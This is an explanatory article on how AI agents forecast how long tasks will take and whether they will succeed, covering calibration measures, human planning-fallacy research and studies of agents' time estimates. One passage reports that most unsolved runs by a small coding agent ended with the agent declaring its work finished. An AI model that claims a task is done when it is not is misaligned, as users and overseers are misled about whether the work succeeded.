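# How AI agents should tell users how long a task will take and whether it will succeed

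## What makes a forecast of time or success a good one?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It works through a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run commands or browse the web and sends it the results. Claude Code and Codex are two harnesses for programming work. The user describes a job, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours. Nobody knows at the start how long the run will take or whether the result will do what the user wanted, but the agent can forecast both for the user. Project managers and weather services have long made forecasts like these, and meteorologists developed much of the method for checking them.

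A developer who finds a bug in her company's login page could fix it herself in about 45 minutes, hand it to an agent and wait, or hand it over and go to lunch. The sensible choice depends on how long the agent will need and how likely it is to get the fix right. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Both reasons depend on a guess about how the agent would perform. When the developer asks, the agent estimates that it will take about 20 minutes and has a 70% chance of fixing the bug.

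### Forecasts, targets and commitments

The "20 minutes" in that answer is a forecast if it describes what will probably happen, but she could also take it as a target, meaning what somebody wants to happen, or as a commitment. McConnell observes in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* that executives who ask for an "estimate" are often asking for a commitment, or for a plan to meet a target. A target can be desirable, or even mandatory, and still be unachievable. A commitment is a promise to deliver particular features, at an agreed standard, by a given day, and it may be bolder or more cautious than the estimate behind it. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, from an OTexts forecasting textbook, makes a similar distinction and adds that people too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

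Mountain Goat Software's *Separate Estimating from Committing* gives an everyday example of how a forecast turns into a promise. A father asks his daughter when she will be ready to leave swimming practice, and she answers 5:15. Had he told her that he would drive away without her if she was late, she might have said 5:25, to allow for a long practice or a queue at the showers. She would still expect to be ready at 5:15, but would add ten minutes because being late would now mean missing her ride.

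An agent's time estimate can easily be read as a target, a commitment or a forecast. If the developer wrote "this shouldn't take more than 20 minutes" in her request, the agent's figure may just repeat her own target. If she books a call with a customer for 20 minutes from now, she has treated a forecast as a commitment. A run of 26 minutes would miss a 20-minute target and break a 20-minute commitment, but it is an ordinary outcome under a forecast with a median of 20 minutes.

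Even when people agree that a number is a forecast, they may mean different things by it. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen had 423 software developers estimate four tasks and then choose the description closest to what they had meant by "estimate". Of these, 37% meant the effort needed if few or no problems came up, and 27% meant the most likely effort. Only 5% meant a figure they were as likely to exceed as not, and 9% meant one they were unlikely to exceed. The remaining 22% meant something else or couldn't say exactly what they had meant. Developers at the same company disagreed about as widely. Jørgensen recommends attaching a probability to the number, and O'Reilly's *Software Estimation Tips* advises anyone given a single figure to ask for its probability.

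### A worked example: 20 minutes and 70%

To attach a probability to a time forecast, an agent needs to estimate how likely the different run times are. Suppose the developer's task has a median run time of 20 minutes (half of the runs finish sooner and half later), and run times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. This distribution suits durations because errors multiply, which makes a run as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it, and because no run can take less than zero time. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives the example of a project estimated at one week that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, but the mean is 1.17 weeks because the long outcome adds more time than the short one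 saves.

A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a given probability. Each quantile here is 20 minutes × e^(0.8z), where z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. For the 75% quantile, z is 0.674, which gives 20 × e^0.54, or about 34 minutes. For the 90% quantile, z is 1.28, which gives about 56 minutes, and for the 10% quantile, z is −1.28, which gives about 7 minutes. The mean is 20 × e^(0.8²/2) = 20 × e^0.32, or about 27.5 minutes.

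| Possible meaning of "estimate" | Minutes | Chance that the run takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile (nearly everything goes well) | 7 | 90% |
| Single most likely value | 10.5 | 79% |
| Median | 20 | 50% |
| Mean | 27.5 | 34% |
| 75% quantile | 34 | 25% |
| 90% quantile | 56 | 10% |

An honest agent could give any number in the middle column. The 7-minute and 56-minute estimates differ only because they use different meanings of the word. Together they also form an 80% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome four times in five.

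The developer needs the mean when she is estimating the total time for several runs. Three tasks like this one, run one after the other, will take about 83 minutes on average, although their medians add up to only 60. For a single task, the useful quantile depends on what she stands to lose if the work is late.

These figures are illustrative but plausible. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) let three current agents work without a time limit on 222 tasks, from exam questions to software engineering. The median run took 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for its GPT-5.6 Sol, so a 20-minute task is somewhat longer than typical. The spread of 0.8 is more of a guess. The experiment repeated few runs, so it can't show how much the time for one task varies between runs, and a forecaster is also uncertain about what the task involves. In one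 dataset of human software projects, Bernhardsson found a median ratio of actual to estimated time of exactly 1 and a mean of 1.81, which suggests an even wider spread. He also found more extreme overruns than a log-normal curve with one fixed spread would produce, because some projects are much less predictable than others. The example may therefore understate the chance that a run takes hours.

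The 70% also needs a definition of success, which has to be passing some named test, for instance that users can log in again and the project's existing tests still pass. The probability is then how often the agent would pass on tasks that look like this one at the start. Even on a single task, the outcome can vary between attempts. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of agents on scientific software, a Gemini model's outcome changed between repeated runs on 33 of 85 tasks, and Astra's changed on eight.

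### The chance of a usable result by a given time

The developer cares more about when she will have a working login page than about when the agent stops, and she can't work that out from "20 minutes" or "70%" alone. If half of runs finish within 20 minutes, and successful and failed runs take equally long, the chance of a usable result within 20 minutes is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. It reaches 50% at roughly 31 minutes, about 53% at 34 minutes and 63% at 56 minutes, and it never passes 70%. Someone who hears "20 minutes, 70% likely to work" and expects a 70% chance of a usable result within 20 minutes is expecting twice the real chance.

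A failed run may not look like a failure when it ends. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that 97% of 3,212 unsolved runs by a small coding agent ended because the agent declared its work finished. A forecast of "done in 20 minutes" can therefore correctly predict when the run will end and still mislead the user about whether the bug will be fixed.

The 35% figure can change considerably if successful and failed runs differ in length, even when the stated median and odds of success stay the same. If every failure came within 20 minutes, only 20% of all runs would succeed within that time. If every run that ended within 20 minutes were a success, the figure would be 50%.

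Successful and failed runs often differ in length. The small agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* averaged 45 seconds on runs that solved the task and 84 on runs that didn't. Failures can also be short or long depending on the model. In *ScienceIDE*, unsuccessful runs averaged 7.7 minutes for a Haiku model and 48.5 for a Qwen model, which often worked until its budget ran out. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, which analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. Within one agent's record, failed runs had more steps than successful ones, but when they compared runs on the same task, the successful runs were longer. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so failed runs look slow in any collection that mixes easy and hard tasks.

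They counted steps rather than minutes and compared different agents on the same task, so their results don't establish what one agent will do on one bug. For a single task whose difficulty is known, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that successful and failed runs take equally long. For a task of unknown difficulty, the better assumption is that failed runs take longer. Suppose successful runs have a median of 17 minutes and failed ones a median of 30, with the same spread of 0.8. Half of all runs still end within 20 minutes, but the chance of a usable result by then is about 41%, up from 35% with equal lengths. An agent with good records could skip the multiplication and directly report the chance of a usable result by a given time.

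### Checking forecasts against outcomes

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with an engineer who asks for the odds of success before delegating a fix. She gets an estimate of 72%, and the patch fails. This failure doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because 28 of every 100 tasks given a 72% chance of success should fail. To judge whether the estimates deserve trust, she would have to compare a set of them with what happened.

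An agent's forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often tasks succeed, so that about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance succeed. They discriminate well if tasks that succeed get higher probabilities than tasks that fail. Suppose three agents forecast the same twenty tasks, of which fourteen succeed. The first states 70% every time, so its forecasts are calibrated but do not discriminate. The second states 90% for ten tasks, nine of which succeed, and 50% for the other ten, five of which succeed, so its forecasts are calibrated and also discriminate. The third sorts the tasks into the same two groups but states 100% and 80%, so its forecasts discriminate as well as the second agent's but are overconfident.

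| Stated odds | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all twenty | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten, 50% for ten | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 100% for ten, 80% for ten | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates. The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the success rate in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width. For the agent that states 100% and 80%, the differences are 0.10 and 0.30, so the error is 0.20. Its overconfidence, the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, is also 0.20. The calibration error is noisy on small sets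 of tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 70% will solve between 10 and 18 tasks in about 97% of twenty-task sets. Even if it states 70% for every task, it will show a calibration error in most sets by luck alone.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen successful task higher odds than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Fourteen successes and six failures make 84 pairs. The agent that states 90% and 50% ranks 45 of them correctly and ties on 34, which gives (45 + 17)/84, or 0.74. The agent that always states 70% ties on every pair and scores 0.50, no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so inflating them all equally leaves it unchanged. For that reason, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of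 weather forecasting specialists, recommends reading it alongside a calibration diagram.

The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. On a task with a true success chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Hathidara gives the general result that the expected score rises with the square of the distance between the stated and the true probability. A forecaster does best by reporting what it believes, which makes this a proper scoring rule. In the table, the inflated forecasts score 0.22, slightly worse than the agent that couldn't tell the tasks apart.

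An agent that always states its base rate, its overall success rate on such work, is calibrated but nearly useless for choosing among tasks. In a similar case from Kaddour and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches for 100 tasks and estimated their chances of success, with a calibration error of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. A standard statistical correction, which adjusts stated probabilities to match observed success rates, cut the calibration error to 0.01. But the correction kept the estimates in the same order, so it didn't make the bad patches easier to identify.

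Time ranges have the same weakness. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges given for them. If the agent gives an 80% range for each of fifty runs, about forty should end inside; if only 27 do, coverage is 54% and the ranges are too narrow. Ranges with correct coverage can still be faulty. If forty runs end inside but the other ten are all late, the developer will have waited past the top of the range, meant to be the 90% quantile, one time in five instead of one in ten. An agent could also get its coverage right by quoting 7 to 56 minutes for every job, whether it is a spelling correction or a rewrite.

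Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, demonstrated this with simulated forecasters. One knew the current state of an artificial "weather" in each of 10,000 rounds, and another knew only the long-run record. A standard calibration check couldn't tell them apart, although the informed forecaster's ranges were about 30% narrower. Their rule is to prefer the sharpest forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, among those that are calibrated. (How to score width and coverage together is a further problem.)

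All of these measures concern what the meteorologist Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called quality, the match between forecasts and events. Murphy also asked for consistency, meaning that the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, and for value, the benefit to someone making a decision. Quality doesn't guarantee value. The Joint Working Group's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. An agent's forecast that it has a 99% chance of correctly renaming a file is similarly unhelpful. Suppose the developer delegates a task whenever the agent's stated chance of success is above 60%. With the agent that always states 70%, she delegates all twenty tasks and six fail. With the one that states 90% or 50%, she delegates ten, of which one fails, and does the other ten herself, including five the agent would have solved. Which agent is more useful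 to her depends on how bad a failed run is compared with an hour of her own work.

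## Why do people misjudge how long their own work will take?

The developer's estimate that she could fix the login bug herself in 45 minutes is also a forecast. People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know their earlier estimates were too low. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the first version of a paper published in 1979. They had noticed it in scientists and writers, who keep underestimating their projects despite years of missed schedules.

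### Late theses

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo and asked when they would hand in their honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate, plus one date for if everything went as well as it possibly could and another for if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator wrote down when each thesis arrived.

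The 33 students who finished had expected to take 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later, so these averages understate the gap. Only 30% of the students finished within their best estimate. Their worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, and 49% finished within them, though a worst-case estimate should cover nearly every outcome.

Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their estimates ranked finishing times well but were poorly calibrated, like those of the agent in the earlier example that stated 100% and 80%. Multiplying every estimate by about 1.6 would have removed the average error without changing their order.

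In a second study, students each chose a piece of coursework they meant to finish within a week. On average, they expected to need 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% sure, on average, that they would meet their predictions, but only 37% of them did. Students who knew the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the result.

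These students were predicting a finishing date, which depends on when someone does the work as well as how long it takes. Coursework with an outside deadline was due in 12.9 days on average. Students expected to finish it in 5.9 days but finished in 11.0. In a later experiment, students took about a week to complete a computer tutorial that needed roughly an hour of work.

### The inside view and the outside view

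Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to the kind of information people use. Someone who takes the "internal approach", which later writers call the inside view, works through the steps of the job at hand. Someone who takes the "external approach", or outside view, starts from how long similar jobs usually take.

The inside view produces low estimates because a plan usually describes what happens if nothing goes wrong. Builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each problem may be unlikely, but if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that adding a safety margin would be enough, because people tend to stay too close to their original estimate.

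Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. In the 67 usable recordings, an average of 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for the work, 3% concerned problems that might come up and 7% concerned past projects. This fits the inside-view account, but students who finished on time were no more likely to have mentioned the past than students who finished late. So few students mentioned it that a difference would have been hard to detect.

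The tutorial experiment tested the idea more directly by changing what 123 students thought about before they predicted when they would finish. One group just made a prediction. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The last group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they finished as close to the deadline as usual, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

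| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling past work did little on its own to change students' predictions. Students reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, then predicted that this time they would finish several days before it. One reason may be that people treat each of their own delays as an exception. In the think-aloud study, students gave more temporary and more specific causes for their own missed predictions than for a friend's.

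When students applied their past experience to the present task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, but they were no more accurate. Some students had become too pessimistic, which balanced out those who were still too optimistic. The experiment also can't separate the effect of using the past record from the effect of writing a gloomier story.

### Wishful thinking and faulty memory

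People may also expect to finish soon because they want to. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book reviewing the research, describes an experiment in which some participants could earn money for folding origami quickly. Those offered money predicted shorter times than unpaid participants but took about as long. In another experiment, people with a strong desire for control predicted shorter times when they were motivated to finish fast, even when predicting how long a bowl would take to fill with tap water.

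If wishful thinking causes the error, paying people to be accurate should reduce it, but the evidence conflicts. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* treats optimism as a pleasure that people weigh against the harm from poor planning, and it cites experiments in which paying for accuracy reduced the bias. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study that offered $2 for a prediction within a minute of the actual time and $4 for one within 30 seconds. The paid group predicted longer times than the unpaid group and was less accurate.

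In a third account, Roy and Christenfeld (2007) argue in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* that people underestimate how long future tasks will take partly because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. They found similar biases in remembered and predicted durations, and the same factors, such as experience with the task, affected both. They also found that underestimation disappeared when the task was new. The other two accounts don't easily explain that last result, since beginners can also plan optimistically and want to finish soon.

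The effect of experience varies between tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that piano players overestimated the length of recently learned pieces by 48% and underestimated the length of pieces they knew extremely well by 19%, as the memory account would suggest. But with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people who had never tried it were more optimistic than people with some experience.

Faulty memory doesn't explain the late coursework very well either. In a class survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. In the tutorial experiment, relying on what they remembered would have made students too pessimistic. Faulty memory therefore seems to better explain errors about how many minutes a familiar task takes, while neglect of the past seems to better explain errors about finishing dates. Wanting to be quick could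 add to either kind of error.

Large projects can overrun for other reasons. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a report on 31 Norwegian road projects that on average met the budgets set when work began, but cost 53% more than the first predictions presented to parliament. They see this as a possible sign of deception, because a low early figure helps a project win approval. Choosing the lowest bid can also lead to overruns, even when the bidders are honest. If ten painters bid for a job and their estimates are right on average, the cheapest bid will probably come from a painter who has underestimated the work.

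### Where the bias disappears or reverses

People don't underestimate task time as consistently as is often believed. In a 2012 systematic review, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found a typical average error of 20–30% and no overall tendency towards optimism or pessimism. For software projects of at least 100 work hours, the median overrun was about 20%. They point out that laboratory tasks are short and have few surprises, so laboratory studies may miss an optimism that appears in ordinary work.

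People often make the opposite error with very short tasks. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008), which studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes, people tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of the long ones.

Part of the tendency to underestimate long tasks and overestimate short ones is a statistical artefact. Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 hours for each of several equally skilled workers doing the same job. Through luck, some will take longer and others will finish sooner. If a researcher then sorts the jobs by actual time, the long ones will look underestimated and the short ones overestimated, although the job was identical. In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's comparison, all seven studies that measured task size by actual time or cost found more underestimation of larger tasks,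 while those that used predicted size found little or no such effect. The effect still appears when researchers set the task size themselves, for instance by giving people stacks of paper to count, so part of it is real.

Observers can err in the other direction and overestimate how long a task will take. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when people in the tutorial experiment would finish. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days, the people doing the work predicted 5.5, and the work took 6.8. Observers who saw only the person's own plans still predicted 8.0 days, so access to past records can't fully explain their caution. Observers also thought about possible obstacles much more often than the people doing the work did. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen looked at estimates of hours of work rather than finishing dates, and found no clear advantage in asking an outsider,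 who may know less about how the job will go.

### Remedies that people have tried

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step correction based on the outside view. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar cases, estimates how their outcomes were distributed, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such intuitions predict results, and moves the estimate towards the class average, moving it further the less predictive the intuitions are. Suppose the developer's past bug fixes took 90 minutes on average, and her guesses have a correlation of 0.6 with the results. Her 45-minute guess is 45 minutes below the average, and the correction keeps 60% of that distance, giving 90 − 0.6 × 45 = 63 minutes. If her guesses had no predictive value, the best forecast would be the 90-minute average.

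Bent Flyvbjerg later developed this procedure into reference class forecasting for large construction projects. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested it but said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. The procedure depends on choosing the right class, because a broad one may contain little that resembles the new case and a narrow one may contain only an unusual result. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a government organisation that based its forecast for a software project on a similar one that had gone unusually well, with an exceptionally skilled team. The new project had ordinary productivity and far exceeded the forecast.

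Measured durations seem to help more than remembered ones. Before people made a prediction, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told them how long similar work had actually taken. In two experiments, they gave students their own earlier times for counting paper or writing an essay. In the third, they gave people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades the average time others had taken. Predictions became more accurate in all three.

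People don't always make good use of feedback on how long their work took. In an unpublished study by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, students predicted their times for a series of similar Sudoku puzzles and learned the actual time after each. Many kept expecting to match or beat their best result so far. Independent studies of the Personal Software Process, a training programme in which programmers compare their predicted and actual times, found no improvement in accuracy.

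Breaking a task into parts usually raises the estimate, which helps only if the estimate was too low. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report both outcomes in two experiments with office tasks. In the first, separate estimates for each task were 9% and 10% too high, while estimates for the group of tasks were only 2% and 5% too high. In the second, separate estimates were 0% and 8% too low, while group estimates were 13% and 26% too low. A study of software work found that estimating by parts gave higher but less accurate estimates. Checklists of easily forgotten activities look more promising. Projects that used them had estimates 10% too low on average, against 38% for projects that didn't, although better-run projects may also be more likely to use checklists.

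Asking people to imagine what could go wrong has a weaker record, and at least two studies found no improvement. A different prompt worked better in a study of software professionals, who first estimated the time under ideal conditions and then the most likely time. This raised their estimates by 30% and made them more realistic.

### What carries over to an AI agent

These experiments tested people, so applying them to agents is partly guesswork. The argument about plans should apply to agents too, because it depends on the structure of the work. An agent's plan for the login bug may also omit a failing test or a package that won't install, and the chance of at least one such problem grows with the number of steps. Procrastination shouldn't delay an agent that starts at once, though the agent may still have to wait for the user to approve an action.

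Unless the harness saves its past run times, an agent has no record of its own speed to misremember or to use as an outside view. Its language model has learned from text in which people describe how long work takes them, and those durations can be wrong for an agent even when they are accurate for people. An agent that uses them could overestimate a task that a person would underestimate, and standard corrections for human optimism would then make the forecast worse. If the agent took the developer's 45 minutes as its own estimate and multiplied it by 1.6, the correction the thesis students needed, it would predict 72 minutes for a task with a median run time of 20 minutes.

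## How well do AI agents predict how long they will take?

AI agents usually overestimate how long their work will take, the opposite of the planning fallacy. The best evidence comes from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's AgentTime, the study that supplied the run times for the worked example. They also asked the three agents to forecast how long each task would take, and the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three.

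### Forecasts for 222 tasks

Each agent received the prompt "How long will it take you to complete this task", followed by the task and a request for a number of minutes, and answered in its usual harness. The same agent then did the task in a separate session, with no requested duration or time limit, so it couldn't speed up or slow down to match its forecast. A timer outside the agent's workspace measured the run.

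| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median run time (minutes) | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Typical error, in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Average bias (forecast ÷ run time) | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Slope (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) | 1.12 (0.97–1.29) | 0.89 (0.78–0.99) |

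The typical error includes errors in both directions, so forecasts of 10 and 40 minutes for a 20-minute run are both wrong by a factor of 2. In the average bias, overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Both measures are geometric means, which suit ratios. An agent with Sol's bias would tell the developer that a 20-minute fix will take about an hour, and she might decide to do it herself in 45 minutes.

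All three agents had the same median forecast, although their median run times differed by a factor of two. Fable 5.1 may therefore have the smallest bias mainly because its runs take longest. Similarly, Astra, OpenAI's newer model, may appear to improve on Sol mainly because its runs take longer. A few answers were unusable or bizarre. Fable 5.1 gave no number for six tasks and zero minutes for two, and Astra forecast 80 hours for one.

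Correcting the average bias would leave most of the error. If Sol's errors roughly follow a log-normal curve, dividing all its forecasts by 3 would reduce the typical error from 3.8 to about 2.6. The other two agents would barely improve. On the same assumption, the errors have a spread of about 1.2 to 1.3 on the log scale, compared with 0.8 in the worked example.

Some error is unavoidable because the same agent can take different amounts of time on the same task. AgentTime ran each task only once, so it can't measure this variation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of its size. Eight models attempted 500 coding tasks four times each, and on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If run times vary about as much as costs, even a forecaster who knew every task's median run time would typically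 be off by a factor of about 1.3, which leaves most of the agents' error unexplained.

### Do the forecasts depend on the task?

An agent that says "15 minutes" for every task and an agent that always triples the true time could have similar typical errors. But the second one can tell long tasks from short ones, and a single correction would fix its forecasts. To separate these cases, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a straight line to the logarithms of forecasts and run times:

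log(forecast) = α + β × log(run time)

The slope β is 0 if the forecast never changes and 1 if doubling the run time doubles the forecast. The slope can be 1 even if every forecast is three times the actual run time, because the tripling only raises α. With a slope of 0.89, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast about 7.8 times as long.

The measured slopes were all close to 1, so Sol's forecasts do rise with task length, and its large bias is a fairly steady overestimate. The true slopes may be slightly higher, because some runs take unusually long by chance, which makes their forecasts look too low and flattens the line.

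The slopes also depend on how varied the tasks are. AgentTime includes exam questions that take a minute or two and research tasks that take hours, and an agent needs little insight to forecast more time for the research. The evidence is less favourable among similar tasks. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (2026), a LessWrong post on an earlier stage of the same project, describes a test with ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had to state a forecast in their first line of output before starting the task. Both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs, with slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19.

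Opus 4.8 nevertheless looked well calibrated. Its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the run time. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes, but its runs averaged only 17.5, and 1% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5. The two models made similar forecasts, so the difference in accuracy came from their run times. When Opus 4.8 finished in under 25 minutes, it had overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

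The ProgramBench test used different models and a different prompt from the main AgentTime experiment, so the narrower set of tasks may not fully explain the lower slopes. Still, a developer who sends her agent one bug fix after another is giving it similar tasks, so its forecasts may be less useful for identifying slow fixes than the AgentTime slopes suggest.

In a follow-up, neither Opus 5 nor Sol became consistently more accurate when given more information about the task. The agents forecast how long ProgramBench tasks would take them, first from the task description alone, then with the documentation, and then with a sandbox where they could also try things out. Sol predicted longer times as it learned more.

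### Tasks that take seconds

Overestimates can be larger on very short tasks. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to forecast how long 68 tasks would take. The tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text, usually took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both models tended to give longer forecasts for longer tasks, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, but with no significant correlation between forecast and actual times.

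The LessWrong post, which covers an earlier version of AgentTime, reports a similar pattern for agents. Fable 5 overestimated its run times by a factor of about 3 and Sol by about 7, with the largest errors on short tasks. Forecasts came close to actual run times only for tasks of several hours. Sol's bias was larger than in the final version, which may be partly because exam questions made up a third of the tasks, compared with less than a quarter in the final version. Agents giving up early doesn't explain the overestimates, because among runs that scored at least 95%, Fable 5 still overestimated by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by 9.9.

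Garikaparthi also tested whether models could predict which of two tasks would take them longer. With randomly chosen pairs they were almost always right, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then selected 26 harder pairs. In 11 of them, the task with the higher difficulty label took less time. For example, an "easy" beginner's programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while a "trivial" task about swapping variables took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs, fewer than expected from guessing. The other three models got five or six right.

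Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by how difficult a task looks. That is plausible, but the test exaggerates the weakness. Difficulty may be a useful guide on most tasks, and these pairs were chosen as exceptions where it fails. The times in four of the pairs also differed by less than 10%, and in one of those four the listed times are in the opposite order. Still, the result suggests that GPT-5 had little other information to use.

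A small test with tools gave more mixed results than the short tasks did. GPT-5 finished all six jobs, such as building a landing page or refactoring old code, in 41 to 75 seconds each, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o overestimated by 11 and 15 times on two jobs that took about ten seconds. Its other four runs lasted just over ten minutes, and it underestimated three of them. The lengths of those four runs were within seven seconds of each other, which suggests that a time limit stopped them. If so, the underestimates were larger than they appear. An agent that gets stuck can take longer than it forecast, even if it overestimates how long most tasks take.

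### Do the forecasts come from human durations?

One possible cause is that the models' training text describes how long tasks take humans. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol in 4,100 fresh sessions how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

Fable 5's forecasts for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Minor wording changes, such as "finish" instead of "complete", shifted the forecasts by only about 10%. Both models also gave slightly shorter forecasts for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent". So the models don't simply repeat human durations when asked about their own. In an extreme case, Fable 5 forecast that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, would take itself 480 minutes and a person 240,000 minutes,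 or about two years of full-time work.

Human durations could still be the starting point for these forecasts. Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold on long ones. If the models start from a human duration and adjust it too little for short tasks, they would overestimate those tasks most, as they did in the earlier version of AgentTime. This would resemble the tendency Kahneman and Tversky saw in people to stay too close to their first estimate. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because it shows only the final forecasts, not how the models reached them.

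Even with a better adjustment, human durations would be an unreliable basis for predicting how long an agent will take. Bai and colleagues compared how many tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) agents used on coding tasks with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for the same tasks. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.32 (1 would mean the same order). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Dividing every human duration by the same number would therefore leave many tasks in the wrong order.

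### What agents know about elapsed time

A language model also has no internal clock. It can't sense how long it has been working, although it can read times that appear in its text. To find out how much agents rely on those, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long their finished runs had taken. The experiment covered 23 tasks, including 10 graduate-level science questions and 10 attempts to reproduce published research. Each agent answered twice in each of five conditions:

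| What the agent had | Result |
|---|---|
| Its finished session, its usual tools and a tool that reports elapsed time | Almost exact |
| Its finished session and its usual tools | Close to the actual time |
| Its finished session but no tools | Little change |
| A reconstructed transcript, outside the harness | Little change |
| The same transcript without timestamps or other time cues | Errors about two to five times as large |

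The agents had been working out the time from details such as file dates and test reports that ended with "Finished in 2.34s". When these cues disappeared, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and Fable 5.1's and Astra's rose to about 2.6.

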